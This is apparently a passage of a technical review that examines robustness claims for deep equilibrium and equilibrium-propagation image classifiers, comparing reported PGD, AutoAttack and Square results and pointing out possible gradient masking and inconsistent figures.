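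The most useful control in the paper is its comparison with conventional networks. Under the same PGD attack at 8/255, ResNet-56 kept 36.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10, VGG16 36.46% and a wide ResNet 35.11%. These networks appear to have had only ordinary training, which normally leaves almost no robustness at this bound. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) found a standard ResNet almost entirely non-robust at 8/255. LyaDEQ leads the three networks by 7 to 9 points, but the test probably overstates their robustness by about 35 points. At 2/255, all three did better than LyaDEQ.

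The ablations don't clearly support the design either. On MNIST, removing the orthogonal layer cut accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 50.35% to 23.23%, well below the plain DEQ. On CIFAR-10, removing it raised accuracy from 43.96% to 46.12%. IBP-monDEQ, the interval-bound network of Wei and Kolter, kept 94.57% accuracy on MNIST, far more than LyaDEQ. On CIFAR-10 it kept only 23.58%.

Chu and colleagues also combined LyaDEQ with three training methods on CIFAR-10: TRADES, PGD adversarial training, and training on a "robust dataset", whose images keep only the features that small perturbations can't easily flip. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

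| Training | I-FGSM, 2/255 | I-FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.38 | 45.80 | 45.04 | 43.96 |
| TRADES | 72.81 | 72.42 | 48.48 | 48.33 |
| Robust dataset | 51.96 | 51.51 | 52.00 | 51.63 |
| PGD | 60.46 | 60.08 | 60.43 | 60.23 |

With any of the three methods, quadrupling the bound lowers accuracy by less than half a point. The TRADES network also has an odd 24-point gap between two attacks that differ only in where they start. If the gradient at the clean image is zero, I-FGSM never moves the image, and 72% is the clean accuracy. This can't be confirmed because the paper lists no clean accuracy for these networks. The 60.23% for PGD training is also higher than the 53.58% of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 described earlier, but that comparison means little while the attack is in doubt.

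### How equilibrium propagation trains a network

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, a 2023 workshop paper by Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tests a different kind of equilibrium network. Each layer has a state, and a function $\Phi$ adds up, over every pair of neighbouring layers, how well the upper layer's state matches the signal from the layer below. The image stays fixed while all the states $s$ update together:

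$$s_{t+1} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial s_t}.$$

This is equivalent to a gradient-descent step of length one on the energy $\tfrac12\|s\|^2 - \Phi$. Signals travel in both directions because each layer's state appears in $\Phi$ together with the states above and below it. The steady state satisfies $s_* = \partial\Phi/\partial s_*$, a fixed-point equation like a DEQ's.

Training compares two periods of settling:

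1. In the free phase, the network settles to $s_*$ with no information about the right answer.
2. In the nudged phase, it starts from $s_*$ and settles again with $-\beta L$ added to $\Phi$, where $L$ is the loss and $\beta$ is a small number. The extra term pulls the state slightly toward the right answer.
3. The weights change in proportion to the difference in $\partial\Phi/\partial w$ between the two steady states, divided by $\beta$.

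Suppose the state $s$ is one number, with $\Phi = wxs$, loss $L = \tfrac12(s-y)^2$, $w = x = 1$ and target $y = 2$. The free phase settles at $s_* = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the nudged state satisfies $s = 1 - 0.1(s-2)$, so it settles at 1.091. Since $\partial\Phi/\partial w = xs$, the rule changes the weight in proportion to $0.091/0.1 = 0.91$, whereas exact gradient descent would give 1.

Mansingh and colleagues used a symmetric version of the rule, which adds a phase that nudges the state away from the answer. In the example, the state settles at 0.889 in that phase, and the estimate becomes $(1.091 - 0.889)/0.2 = 1.01$. Each weight's update depends only on the two layers it connects, which suits low-power hardware modelled on the brain.

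They expected robustness because the steady states act as attractors. Their appendix proposes that the chance of a perturbed image settling into a different state grows as a power of the perturbation's size. The formula as printed gives the chance of settling into the same state, which would make larger perturbations safer. They did not measure the exponent. Even a low chance under random perturbations would be weak evidence of robustness to an attacker, who searches for the rare perturbations that work.

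### How the attacks on these networks worked

Mansingh and colleagues computed gradients for their attacks by differentiating the loss of the prediction at free-phase step $t$ with respect to the image, rather than by using the training rule. They could do this because the network gives a prediction after any number of free-phase steps. They describe this gradient as exact because the settling process is differentiable. PGD took 20 steps, each an eighth of the bound.

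To look for masking, they varied the number of settling steps in the attack from 10 to 70. If settling hid the gradient, the network should have looked more robust after more steps. Instead, more steps made the attack stronger, and the curves for 60 and 70 steps overlapped. This makes a vanishing gradient less likely. Their mathematical argument for why the attack stops improving is weaker because it covers only the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. It leaves out the derivative of the prediction with respect to the image, which they acknowledge may be difficult to evaluate.

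They also ran a CW attack, Square on 600 images from each dataset, and a version of AutoAttack that replaces FAB with DeepFool, an older search for small perturbations. The equilibrium network had four convolutional layers and a readout layer. They compared it with a conventional network of the same depth, two adversarially trained copies of that network and a vision transformer, training five of each with different random seeds. The adversarial training used Euclidean bounds of 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100.

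| Network | Clean | PGD, Euclidean 0.49 | AutoAttack variant, 8/255 | Square, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 88 / 67 | 15 / 13 | 5 / 7 | 13 / 12 |
| Adversarially trained, 0.5 | 82 / 62 | 71 / 43 | 21 / 17 | 50 / 32 |
| Adversarially trained, 1.0 | 74 / 56 | 72 / 47 | 36 / 26 | 55 / 38 |
| Vision transformer | 85 / 59 | 36 / 14 | 7 / 7 | 15 / 11 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88 / 64 | 44 / 24 | 15 / 6 | 47 / 24 |

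The abstract describes the equilibrium network's robustness as comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, this is roughly true under the Square attack, where the equilibrium network trails them by 3 and 8 points. The sampling error with 600 images is about 4 points. Under PGD, it trails them by 27 and 28 points. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, it does no better than the undefended conventional network.

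The paper's average scores on CIFAR-10, across all attacks and strengths, are 0.58 for the equilibrium network and 0.60 and 0.61 for the adversarially trained ones. Much of that similarity comes from very small perturbations, which hardly affect any of the three. The adversarially trained networks were also a weak comparison at 8/255 per pixel, because they had trained against a different kind of perturbation.

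The equilibrium network's CIFAR-10 figure of 15% under AutoAttack is doubtful. Its four AutoAttack results (86, 63, 44 and 15%) are identical to its PGD results, although the attacks and the types of bound differ. This is probably a copying error. The paper's text also ranks the adversarially trained networks above the equilibrium network under AutoAttack, but at 5/255 the reported figures are 44% for the equilibrium network and 40% for one of the adversarially trained networks.

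The baselines are also inconsistent. The network trained at a bound of 1.0 has 74% clean accuracy but 78% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. AutoAttack counts images the model already misclassifies as failures, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy for the same model and images. The two figures therefore probably come from different images or models, and differences of four or five points in these results are weak evidence.

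The CW results could also be a sign of masking. The attack penalises large perturbations but has no hard limit on their size, and a constant $c$ sets how much weight goes to causing an error. Accuracy should therefore fall to zero when $c$ is large enough. At the largest value tested, $c = 1$, the equilibrium network kept 29% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 2% for the conventional network, and 8% on CIFAR-10. Perhaps $c$ was still too small, and raising it further would show whether accuracy reaches zero.

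### The checks side by side

The table marks whether the papers ran each of the checks from the earlier sections.

| Check | LyaDEQ | Equilibrium propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence under attack | Not run | Unclear: PGD's success levels off by 70 steps, but the paper gives no measure of distance from equilibrium |
| Correct gradient | Unclear: the paper does not state how it differentiates through the solver | Run: derivative of the prediction after a set number of settling steps |
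| Intermediate states | Not run | Run: PGD on predictions after 10 to 70 steps |
| Query attacks | Not run | Run: Square, 600 images per dataset |
| Transfer attacks | Not run | Not run |
| Certificate | Not run: the stability proof gives no radius for images | Not run |

The evidence does not support the claim that LyaDEQ is robust. The published 43.96% on CIFAR-10 is only an upper bound, and both the flat accuracy curve and the high scores of the conventional networks suggest that it is far too high. A re-test could start with APGD using a margin loss, then run Square. The obvious surrogate for a transfer attack is LyaDEQ's own ResNet-20 feature extractor with a linear classifier on top. The network is small, so these attacks should take little compute.

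The equilibrium propagation claim has better support. Under the Square attack, the equilibrium propagation network kept 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 5/255, against 26% for the conventional network, and 36% against 18% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 18 points more than Square did, as expected when gradients are useful. These results make it plausible that the network resists small perturbations better than a conventional one, but they do not show that it is as robust as an adversarially trained one.

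It is also unclear whether settling causes the improvement, because the conventional network had a different training rule and used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations. A fairer control would be the same energy-based network trained by backpropagating through the settling steps.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Three of the same researchers wrote the one direct follow-up to the equilibrium propagation paper. Mansingh, Kenyon and Teti (2025), in *Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models*, trained ordinary feedforward networks to imitate the settled states. They report similar robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under white-box and black-box attacks, with much faster inference.

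If that result holds up, it weakens the attractor explanation, because a feedforward network doesn't settle. The robustness would then come from the features the equilibrium network learned. The result would also make it less likely that the settling process masks gradients, since standard gradients work on a feedforward network unless its loss saturates. The imitation network is also a natural surrogate for the missing transfer attack on the original network.

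LyaDEQ has not been retested, but in February 2026 *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* still listed it among earlier work as a robust DEQ.

Newer work still claims robustness from a network's dynamics alone. Habibi and colleagues pretrained a network of coupled oscillators to predict one altered view of an image from another. Without adversarial training, it kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averaged gradients over 20 random runs. This is slightly above the best AutoAttack figure on RobustBench, 75.28%, though the two protocols differ.

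They ran more checks than either of the earlier papers, including Square, images transferred from a ResNet-50, and PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts. They also found that when each oscillator had four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy improved but robust accuracy collapsed. The two-dimensional network could have a special kind of stability, or a numerical property that makes attacks fail. The method also has a deterministic variant, which an evaluator could attack without averaging over random runs.
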